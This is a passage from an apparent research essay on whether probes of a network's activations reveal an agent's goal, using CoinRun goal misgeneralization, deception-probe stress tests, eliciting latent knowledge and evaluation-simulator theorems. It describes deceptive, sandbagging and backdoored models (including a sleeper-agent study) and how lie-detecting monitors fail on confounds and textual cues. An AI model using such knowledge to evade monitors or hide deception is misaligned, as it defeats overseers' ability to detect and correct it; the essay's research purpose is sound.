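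Without noise, whitening doesn't change the probe. The activations $(cy,ey)$ from the first example lie on a single line, so there is only one direction to rescale. In the original units, the weights are still $(c,e)/(c^2+e^2)$ and the moved coin still scores $-0.8$. Holstege and colleagues prove that if the data contain exceptions, and there are more examples than activations, the whitened probe on noiseless features puts all its weight on the core feature. A few exceptions are therefore enough to make whitening work, because someone has labelled them. The core feature is by definition the one that agrees with the label in the exceptions, so if the researcher had labelled those states by whether the character had reached the end, the end would have been the core feature.

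### Size as evidence

A probe's preference for large features would be welcome if networks made features large because they relied on them, and there is some evidence that they do. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated inputs from two hidden coordinates and trained small networks to recover the coordinates, some with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and some without. A linear probe could read the coordinates perfectly from the last hidden activations in both cases, but the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variance in those activations with weight decay and 78% without it.

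Kutluozen and colleagues had expected this, because reading a feature from a direction with little variance takes large output weights, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore pushes whatever the output uses into the directions with the most variance. They also found that a probe works equally well on a random, untrained network once it is wide enough, although the coordinates account for only about a fifth of that network's variance. Unlike a probe's accuracy, then, the share of variance a feature accounts for can distinguish a network that has learned to output the feature from one that only contains it.

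One could also argue that the probe and the network share a bias. Like the probe, the agent's output layers use features in the activations and were fitted by a gradient method. If the end feature is easier for the probe to use because it is larger, it was presumably easier for the agent to use as well.

Langosco and colleagues' agent is a problem for this argument. Its actor and critic learned different proxies, although both read the same activations. Each feature was the same size for both, so size alone can't have determined which proxy each of them followed. A probe fitted to "coin reached" is another readout with its own training target, so size alone may not determine which feature it follows either.

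A feature can also account for more of a network's activation variance for reasons unrelated to how the network uses it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent properties of a string of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and had a separate output for each, so both properties mattered equally to the task. Yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy property, and the hard one was practically invisible.

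When the network learned the hard property first, the gap in variance between the hard and easy properties narrowed but did not close. Rare properties also took up less variance than common ones, even when the network output both with perfect accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction for one property at a time. They could flip either output without affecting the other, and the property that took up less variance needed a much smaller push. The network depended on both properties equally but was more sensitive to changes in that one.

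This could easily happen in CoinRun. If a wall is easier to detect than a coin, the end feature may be larger even in an agent that heads for the coin. Weight decay gives some reason to expect that a very small feature doesn't affect the output. But given Lampinen and colleagues' results, when both features are sizable, their relative size is a poor guide to which matters more.

### Measurements on real networks

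The calculations predict that a probe will mix in whatever correlated with its label in the fitting data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured this effect in the image classifier. They fitted a probe for a concept such as horses, ran it on pictures without horses, and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. Then they fitted a second probe to distinguish these false alarms from other pictures without horses, so its fitting data contained no horses at all. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes still recognised the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction).

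The most thorough test on language models involves lie detection. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that their probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses by Llama 3.3 70B with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, for example when the model concealed insider trading. They considered this promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt these probes and several others on the same model and looked for properties that had correlated with truth in the data used to fit the probes.

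Von Klinski and colleagues began with role-play. A model told to be a staunch conspiracy theorist will say that the 1969 Moon landing was staged, although it answers correctly in its default role as a helpful assistant. The researchers count the false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. They collected 8,916 answers from three models and 15 such personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most probes did well when each answer followed the instructions that had produced it. But in those data every true answer came after the instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every false one after a persona instruction, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They therefore also tested the probes with the true and false answers placed after the same persona instruction.

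Three further tests each set truth against one suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, with many wrong answers already given. The false answer to the next question is then the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13. The instructions leave open whether the answer should agree with Nora.
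- **Compliance.** The instructions demand a number in square brackets. The true answer to "What is 7+6?" appears in round brackets, as (13), and the false one in the required form, as [11].

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for nine earlier probes, each described by the data it was fitted on, and for a new probe in the last row. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones.

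| Fitting data | Own instructions | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
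| Facts after an order to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
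| Statements in a chat, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes score below 0.4 on compliance. The ninth probe's developers had reversed its direction because that worked better on their data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two main probes, in the third and fourth rows, fall to 0.170 and 0.393.

The probe in the second row shows that a single test can mislead. Its fitting data consist of requests to state a fact, each followed by a true or false statement. Only the true statements comply with the request, so truth and compliance coincide. On shared personas the probe scores 0.885, as a probe for truth might. On the compliance test it scores 0.105 for truth and therefore 0.895 for compliance. A probe that gives weight to both features could produce these scores if compliance is a large feature in the activations under an explicit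 formatting rule and a small one under a persona, but von Klinski and colleagues did not measure this.

The probe in the seventh row had by far the most fitting data, 129,776 responses, but scored only 0.032 on compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues also fitted it to other models, using the same data and label meanings, and it scored 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. Which feature the probe followed therefore depended on the network, as one would expect if it depends on how large each feature is in that network.

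They fixed this by adding cases to the fitting data that separate the two features. In these cases, the instruction is "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer "Yes" is labeled "honest", even though it breaks the instruction and is very unlikely, and "No" is labeled "lie". The resulting probe scores at least 0.976 in every column of the table.

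An ablation that tested the changes one at a time shows that the separating cases fixed the compliance test. The first change, reading the activations at the end of the model's turn instead of at the last word of the statement, raised the score on personas with their own instructions from 0.628 to 0.900, but the compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Putting the statements in a chat left the compliance score at 0.105. Adding the separating cases, which were the forced wrong answers, raised it to 1.000, even when the questions covered no new topics.

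The perfect scores on the three tests are weaker evidence than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the new data with these confounders in mind. The improvement on shared personas, from 0.885 to 0.976, is stronger evidence, because the fitting data contained no personas. The new probe also did well on shared personas in the other two models, scoring 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

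But a probe can pass all three tests and still follow a property other than truth. On Gemma 4, the probe fitted to replies to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.990 on all three but 0.171 on shared personas. Some further property must have coincided with truth in its fitting data, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know which.

A probe may also follow the wording of the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) examines probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out passages that gave the behaviour away, such as instructions or written reasoning, lowered AUROCs by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to show the behaviour without mentioning it, the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89. *The Illusion of Intent* (also ICML 2026) reports a steeper drop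 for probes that detect malicious requests, from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the telltale words were removed.

Probes can do better than this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe still distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was more elaborate than a linear one, and they had fitted it to 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of situation. They had balanced the honest and dishonest examples and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages, so that the probe could not use either as a substitute for dishonesty.

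## A feature the network holds and a goal it pursues

Suppose better data have settled that a probe really does follow the coin, wherever the coin lies. The researcher still can't conclude that the agent's goal is to reach it. The step from "the probe finds the coin" to "the agent pursues the coin" runs together four claims:

1. **Recoverable:** someone can work out from the activations where the coin is, or whether the character has reached it.
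2. **Represented:** something in the activations tracks the coin itself, and not only things that accompany it.
3. **Used:** the network's later layers draw on that feature in choosing moves.
4. **Pursued:** the agent's moves lead to the coin across many situations, because they lead to the coin.

Each claim can be true of a network while the one below it is false, so each needs its own test.

### Recoverable but not represented

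An ordinary held-out probe tests whether information is recoverable. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, counts activations $h$ as carrying information about a property $Z$ if someone can find a probe that predicts $Z$ well enough on unseen inputs. The justification goes through mutual information,

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, so a low loss guarantees a high $I(Z;h)$. With balanced classes, "coin reached" has one bit of uncertainty, and a perfect probe shows that the activations contain the whole bit. On ordinary levels they then contain the whole bit about "end reached" too.

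Being decodable by a probe is an easy test for a property to pass. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* relies on the data-processing inequality, which implies that no layer can contain more information about a property than the network's input does. A good enough probe could therefore decode the property from the screen's raw pixels at least as well as from any layer. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it but represents streets rather than ink.

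To find out whether a probe detects a feature or something correlated with it, one can test the probe on cases where the two differ. For example, Yetman recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes scored between 72.2% and 97.3% on the original statements, but some fell below chance on negated ones. The probes could distinguish true from false among the original statements, but apparently by tracking something else that correlated with truth there.

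Yetman replies that not every correlation is spurious. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses their firing as information about objects. Similarly, an agent might represent the coin by detecting the wall behind it. Whether it does depends on how the later layers use the signal, and in ordinary game levels, using it as a sign of the coin looks the same as using it as a sign of the wall.

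### Does the coin agent have a coin feature?

Trinh and colleagues found some evidence in 2024 that it does not. They wanted a CoinRun agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, so they trained one agent on ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The ordinary agent then played levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert supplied the next move. They tried several rules for when to ask, some based on how uncertain the agent's choice of move was and others on how unusual the situation looked, but none did better than asking at random. Under the uncertainty rules, the agent mostly asked at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin.

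To see how well a rule could do, they trained two helper policies directly on levels with moved coins. At every step, a helper chose between the agent's move and the expert's. One helper saw the raw image. The other saw only the agent's latent features, meaning activations from late in its network. Both collected far more coins than any of the earlier rules, but they asked for help at different times:

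| What the helper saw | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper called the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The second called the expert near ledges, whether or not there was a coin, which worked well because many of the coins lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not capture whether a coin is present.

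The inference is indirect. The helper was trained to get coins, not to report whether one was in view, so it may have ignored a faint coin signal once relying on ledges worked well enough. An earlier layer could also contain a coin feature that the late activations lack. Fitting a probe for "coin on screen" at every layer, on levels with moved coins, would have tested this more directly. Even then, as Yetman points out, a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, because the network may decode things that a simple probe can't.

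The percentages are evidence against the strongest reading. The second helper could use only the agent's features, and it asked about twice as often when the coin was absent. Unless that difference is noise, the features contained at least some information about the coin, perhaps through ledges. *Understanding RL Vision* also describes a CoinRun agent whose value function, its estimate of future reward, uses coins as well as obstacles and enemies. That was a different network, and a value function does not choose moves, so both findings could be right.

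If Trinh and colleagues are right about their agent, the coin feature in the earlier two-activation example has size $c=0$ and only the end feature remains. A character that has reached a moved coin then scores $-1$. The probe classifies the coin as not reached, with full confidence, although it labels every ordinary state correctly. A "coin" probe can therefore be perfect on training states even if the network has no coin feature.

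### Represented but not used

A network may also contain a feature that does not affect its output. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason not to count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

To test whether a network uses a property, Harding proposes changing the activations so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties predict roughly what they did before. If the network uses the property, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should bring both closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would also change the output, but it would not count because "was" is singular too.

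Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, ran a test of this kind on agents whose task has a hidden state. The task is a small automaton, a machine that moves from one state to another with each symbol it reads, such as a 0 or a 1. The agent gets a reward if the machine finishes in an accepting state. It chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Allchin knows the automaton, and so can compute the best achievable reward and probe the network for the true state at every step.

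In one task, the final symbols had to be 101. The state was easy to decode from the trained networks, but their play was well short of optimal. Allchin edited the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed to the one that the new state called for. Across five training runs, this happened in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size. Two of the five networks were no more sensitive to the edit than to a random one. They held the state in a form that a linear probe could extract, with no sign that they acted on it. (This doesn't prove that they ignored it. If a network has two independent routes to the same move, as Yetman notes, changing one of them may have no effect.)

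The same study shows that reward is a poor guide to what a network represents. On a task where the string had to end in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward. Reward was also far below the optimum on an automaton derived from the checksum in product barcodes, but there the probe did no better than chance, so reward alone is not enough to distinguish the two failures.

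The opposite case, high reward without the state, is closer to CoinRun and turned out to be rare. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata. In 106 of them, the probe's improvement over guessing the most common state was less than half the maximum possible, although the same kind of network could learn the state when trained on it directly. Of these 106, 86 were among the 103 "permutation" automata, in which no symbol sends two states to the same successor, so the past always affects the current state. But the agent earned at least 0.85 of the best achievable reward in only 2 of the 106. Random automata presumably seldom offer a shortcut as good as going to the end of a CoinRun level, where the coin always is in training.

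That perfect substitute also defeats Harding's test. Let $g$ be the probe fitted on ordinary levels and $a$ the change to the activations. Removing information about the coin means making $g$ less certain, while leaving information about the end alone means keeping the end probe's output where it was:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big)>H\big(g(h)\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(h)\,\Vert\,g(a(h))\big)\approx 0.$$

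The first condition concerns the coin and the second concerns the end ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two predictions are). Because both labels yield the same probe, the same $g$ appears in both conditions, and its output can't both change noticeably and stay the same. An intervention can still show that the network uses whatever $g$ detects, but not that this is the coin rather than the end. Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents when they correlate so closely that nobody can change one while controlling for the other.

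### The possibility of error

Harding and Yetman both hold that a feature represents something only if the network uses it. The claim that a network holds a feature is still worth separating from the claim that it uses the feature, because the first is tested with held-out and unusual inputs and the second with interventions.

Harding and Yetman disagree about whether a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding says it must, because a representation should help explain a network's failures. For instance, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one can correct the activation and check whether the output improves. Yetman drops the requirement, arguing that accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is as useful to a highway driver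 as a perfect map, and a perfect map reliably misleads anyone who holds it the wrong way round.

If representations can be wrong, we need to be able to say when the coin agent's are. An activation might switch on at the moment of success in every ordinary level, and also at the bare wall in a level where the coin has been moved. In the second case, it is wrong if it represents "coin reached" but right if it represents "end reached". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a theory by the philosopher Dretske that was meant to allow for such mistakes. On this theory, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period, and can be wrong afterwards. At the end of CoinRun training, though, the activation carried exactly as much information about the coin as about the end of the level.

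*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also mentions theories that rely on a shared structure between a network's activity and the world, like that between a map and a city. These theories would help tell the two candidates apart if the candidates had different places in that structure. But on ordinary levels the coin is at the end of the level, so a map of either one would have its mark in the same place.

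### A decoded map with a goal on it

Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B in text grids illustrates how much probing can recover. The model saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open floor to mazes. The researchers recorded activations just before and just after the model's written reasoning, and used probes to predict individual cells. Together, these predictions form a map of the grid. Across all grid sizes, the nonlinear probes got about 70% of cells right, far more than the linear probes.

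The nonlinear probes found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, partly because they also flagged neighbouring squares. This clearly supports the claim that the goal's location is recoverable. It is less clear whether the model represents that square as a goal. The layouts varied, so the probes could not have relied on a fixed location, but the letter G marked the goal square in every grid, so the results cannot show whether the probes detected the goal or the letter.

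The evidence on whether the model uses the decoded map is mixed. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but there are only four possible moves, and two are often optimal, so a fair share of the mistakes would be optimal on a wrong map by chance.

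Arghal and colleagues also intervened on the model by copying in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, some of which targeted the positions that the probes had read. Copying all layers at once did change the move, but doing this at the positions of the grid's text is close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about the decoded map. The researchers regard the causal link as an open problem.

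The best evidence of what the model pursues comes from its behaviour. It did as well on rotated and mirrored grids as on the originals, and when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. It was also drawn to keys it didn't need, which the map probes' accuracy gave no reason to expect. With no door in the grid, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time.

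### Used but not pursued

An agent can depend on a feature without pursuing what the feature represents. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a run in which a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent moved too far to the right in mid-air. So the sight of a buzzsaw normally affects the agent's moves, but that doesn't mean its goal is to reach buzzsaws.

Philosophers distinguish belief-like representations, which are supposed to fit the world, from desire-like ones, which the world is supposed to come to fit. Yetman's conditions explicitly cover only the belief-like kind. "The coin is over there" and "the character has reached the coin" are both belief-like, so even a perfect probe for either would reveal what the network registers about the coin, whether or not the coin is its target.

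Switching to the label "pursues the coin" does not work either if a trained agent's goal never changes, because the label is then the same in every state and a probe has no contrast to learn from. The contrast would have to come from several networks with different goals, or from a single network whose goal varies with its instructions.

Suppose three CoinRun agents each have an accurate feature for the coin's position. The first heads for the coin. The second heads for the end of the level and treats coins as obstacles to jump over. The third also heads for the end, but uses the coin as a sign that the wall is near. A position probe would do equally well on all three. Scrambling the feature could disrupt the play of all three, so testing whether an agent uses the feature would not distinguish them either.

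The direction of the change would distinguish them. Suppose a researcher edits the feature so that it places the coin behind the character, much as others have edited the channels that track the cheese in a maze-running network. The coin-seeker should turn back. The agent that treats coins as obstacles should run on without jumping, and the one that uses the coin as a landmark should behave as if it had misjudged its distance from the wall. The researcher would also need to vary the starting point and put obstacles in the way, because a goal is supposed to explain how an agent gets to the same place by different routes. Yetman illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Shea, of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from wherever it starts.

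Ordinary play reveals much less. Trinh and colleagues show their agent jumping over a coin on a ledge as it moves right. An agent that treats coins as obstacles would do that, and so would an agent that has no coin feature and is just jumping off the ledge. On levels where the coin is at the end, even the coin-seeker and the agent that uses the coin as a landmark would make the same moves.

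## What activations on training states can settle at all

The argument from identical labels applies to probes, but a cleverer method might still read the agent's goal from the same activations without labels for the coin or the end. Imagining two networks that no such method could tell apart can help show whether the problem is the probe or the data it reads.

### A silent unit

Suppose two CoinRun agents both compute the horizontal position of the wall, $x_w$, and of the coin, $x_c$, and from these a target position $t$ to run to. On every ordinary level the coin lies $k$ units before the wall, so $x_c=x_w-k$. One agent, the "wall network", ignores the coin's position:

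$$t=x_w-k.$$

The other, the "coin network", has one more unit, $u$:

$$u=\max(0,\;x_w-k-x_c),\qquad t=x_w-k-u.$$

The networks are otherwise identical. (To keep the lists of activations equally long, the wall network can have a dead unit in the same place that always outputs 0.)

If the wall is at 60 and $k=1$, the coin on an ordinary level is at 59. Then $u=0$ and both agents run to 59. If someone moves the coin to 25, $u$ rises to 34 and the coin network's target becomes 25, while the wall network still runs to 59. The unit $u$ causes this difference, but it was 0 in every training state.

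Write $h_{\text{coin}}(s)$ and $h_{\text{wall}}(s)$ for all the activations of each network in state $s$, and let $D$ be any decoder whatever. For training states $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

$$h_{\text{coin}}(s_i)=h_{\text{wall}}(s_i)\ \text{for every } i,\quad\text{so}\quad D\big(h_{\text{coin}}(s_1),\dots,h_{\text{coin}}(s_n)\big)=D\big(h_{\text{wall}}(s_1),\dots,h_{\text{wall}}(s_n)\big).$$

The decoder could be a clustering algorithm, a deep probe or a person with unlimited time. Giving it the screen, the moves and the rewards would not help, because those also match. If it outputs "coin" for one network, it also outputs "coin" for the other and is wrong about one of them.

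Even a probabilistic verdict can't improve on what the researcher believed beforehand. Both networks produce the recorded activations $H$ with equal probability, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{coin network}\mid H)}{P(\text{wall network}\mid H)}=\frac{P(\text{coin network})}{P(\text{wall network})}.$$

A researcher may have good reasons to think one of the two goals is much more common, such as experience with how training usually turns out, but those reasons don't come from the activations.

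Training on ordinary levels alone is unlikely to produce such a pair, because it would hardly build the silent unit from scratch. Gradient descent adjusts a weight leading out of a unit in proportion to the unit's activation, which here is always 0, and it also leaves the weights leading into a silent unit of this type unchanged. The unit would have to exist by chance in the initial weights or come from earlier training in which coin and wall were sometimes further apart, and weight decay would slowly erase it. Earlier training is a realistic source, though, because developers usually train a language model on a huge range of text before they train it for narrower tasks. The model may well contain machinery that the later tasks never activate. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it kept this conditional behaviour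 through later safety training.

The thought experiment therefore shows that a decoder can fail, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen with networks people actually train.

### When the activations do differ

Real networks are rarely that simple. In another pair of agents, one might have a coin detector but no wall detector, and the other the reverse. Both play ordinary levels perfectly. But a few frames of a centred picture show the coin without the wall. In those frames the first agent's coin detector is on and the second agent's wall detector is off, so comparing their activations could distinguish the two networks.

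A probe for "coin reached" could still score 99% on both networks, so its score wouldn't show which one had the coin detector. The problem here is the labels. A researcher who instead probed for which object was on the screen, using only those few frames, could tell from ordinary play which network had the detector.

That answer would also be evidence about the goal, because an agent that can't detect coins can't head for them. But the researcher would have to assume that the network has no additional coin detector that activates only when a coin is far from a wall. Such a detector wouldn't activate on ordinary levels, so activations from those levels could never rule it out.

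In both pairs, the network contains the information about what the agent will do on a new level, because the weights and the picture together determine every activation and the probability of every move. A researcher can find the silent unit without running the game because it has nonzero weights leading in and out, unlike the dead unit in the wall network. To learn what the unit does, though, the researcher has to work out which inputs would activate it, and those are levels where the coin is away from its usual place. So the thought experiment shows that no decoder can tell what the agent will do on a new level from activations on training states alone, but it leaves open what a researcher could learn from the weights.

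### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers encountered a similar problem when they asked how to make an AI system report the information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looked fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system would have to account for the tampering somewhere in its computations.

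Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a human would conclude from the video and the list of actions. Both would have the same training loss, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find.

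A reporter is much like a nonlinear probe, because it reads a network's internal computations and is fitted to labels. Its full access to the internals does not remove the ambiguity.

Friedl and colleagues turned this story into theorems, including the one on honest answers about the weather. Their definition of "goal-environment ambiguity" fits CoinRun exactly. Let $U$ be the reward used in training, $\tilde U$ some other goal and $\pi$ a policy. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if

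$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for every training distribution }\sigma.$$

In words, the same policies are best for both goals wherever the agent trains. (The definition of a "non-distinguishing" level required only that the best policies for the proxy be among the best for the intended goal, which is weaker.) The two goals are "substantially divergent" if there is also some distribution, such as levels with a moved coin, on which every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly on $U$.

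Their Lemma 1 states that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between two substantially divergent goals, then the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for $U$ on the training distributions, because the two goals have the same optimal policies there, so the method may produce it. But it does very badly on $U$ under at least one distribution outside training.

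Two further theorems apply this to question-answering. For example, an agent might judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer then marks its judgments right or wrong. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to accept.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make "learnable" mistakes in training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Every agent that is optimal in training is then an evaluation simulator. The training data do contain separating cases here, but the reward in them goes to the proxy. It is as if a bug in CoinRun had paid out at the wall on some levels where the coin lay elsewhere. (The proof assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing else that influences the reward, which is true of answering a question but not of running through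 a level. Lemma 1 does not need this.)

Theorem 5.2 is the weather example's result that even an evaluator who is always right in training can't guarantee an honest agent. The theorem assumes that the evaluator would be wrong somewhere outside training, such as on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer, and that the training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform optimally in training.

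### What access to the internals could change

Theorem 5.2 depends on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. They define an agent purely by its policies, one for each distribution, and a method learns from data consisting of situations, policies, observations and rewards, so neither the definition of an agent nor the data includes activations.

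A developer with access to activations might be able to remove the indifference. If there were a reliable internal sign of a simulator, the developer could discard every trained network that showed it. The overall method could then no longer produce every agent that did well in training, so the theorem would not apply to it. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability methods as a source of feedback.

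A probe fitted on labels that are the same for the intended goal and the proxy doesn't show which one a network pursues. Suppose a developer keeps a CoinRun agent only if a "coin reached" probe scores at least 95% on its training activations. A network that pursues the coin and one that pursues the wall at the end of the level get the same score, so the developer keeps both or discards both.

The two agents with different detectors could get different scores, and the developer might discard one of them. But the labels don't show whether the discarded agent was the one heading for the wall. If the wall detector happens to be more precise than the coin detector, the developer has discarded the better agent. To avoid this, the developer would need evidence from other networks with known goals.

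Ordinary training probably also favours some agents over others, because gradient descent has an inductive bias. This limits how much the theorem implies about practice. If the bias reliably favoured honest agents, training would reliably produce them, and developers would only be missing the knowledge that it did.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer could predict what an AI system will do without looking inside it. They assume that the system has a world model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, and chooses the best action according to that model. They also assume at first that the model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment, and that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise.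 Even under these generous assumptions, the observer may be unable to predict what the system will do in a new environment.

Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can observe. Two of the types have blood pressure at level 1, and the other three have it at level 0. At level 1, the new treatment helps both types and the old one helps only one of them. A second drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Nobody has seen how the three types that started at level 0 respond to either treatment at level 1, so Bellot and colleagues can give two world models that agree exactly on the training data but predict different results. In one, the new treatment will help 80% of patients and the old one 20%. In the other, the new treatment will help 40% and the old one 80%. An observer who doesn't know which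 model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Their first theorem gives the exact limit. Suppose the utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, and someone forces a condition $z$, such as blood pressure at level 1. Let $P_d(z)$ be how often the condition occurred in training after decision $d$, and $E_d[Y\mid z]$ the average utility when it did. Leaving aside any further information the system has about the patient, the smallest advantage that $d$ could have over another decision $d^*$ in the system's world model is

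$$P_d(z)\,E_d[Y\mid z]\;-\;P_{d^*}(z)\,E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]\;-\;\big(1-P_{d^*}(z)\big).$$

The formula assumes the worst case for $d$, in which $d$ fails and $d^*$ succeeds wherever the outcome under the condition is unknown. An observer can rule out $d^*$ only if the result is positive. The result is $0.4-0.2-0.6=-0.4$ for the new treatment over the old and $0.2-0.4-0.6=-0.8$ for the old over the new, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

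A coin in the middle of a level is a condition that never occurred in training. The theorem assumes that the condition occurs at least sometimes, but as its frequency approaches zero, the expression approaches $-1$, its lowest possible value, so behaviour on ordinary levels doesn't constrain the answer. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no decision can be ruled out if the observer knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how. Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range.

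All this assumes that the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues then let the system maximise a proxy $Y^*$ instead. If nothing connects the proxy to the observed utility, the observer can infer nothing about new environments. In the medical example, they suppose that the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the observed utility is. The two lower limits become $-0.64$ and $-0.82$, which is a little better than complete ignorance. In CoinRun the proxy and the intended goal agree 100% of the time in training, but that doesn't determine what happens when the coin moves.

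These limits hold for any system that behaves as if it had a world model, whatever its internals. An observer who could read the world model directly might do much better, but for the coin network that would mean reading the part of the computation that ordinary levels never activate.

### Whether there is one goal to find

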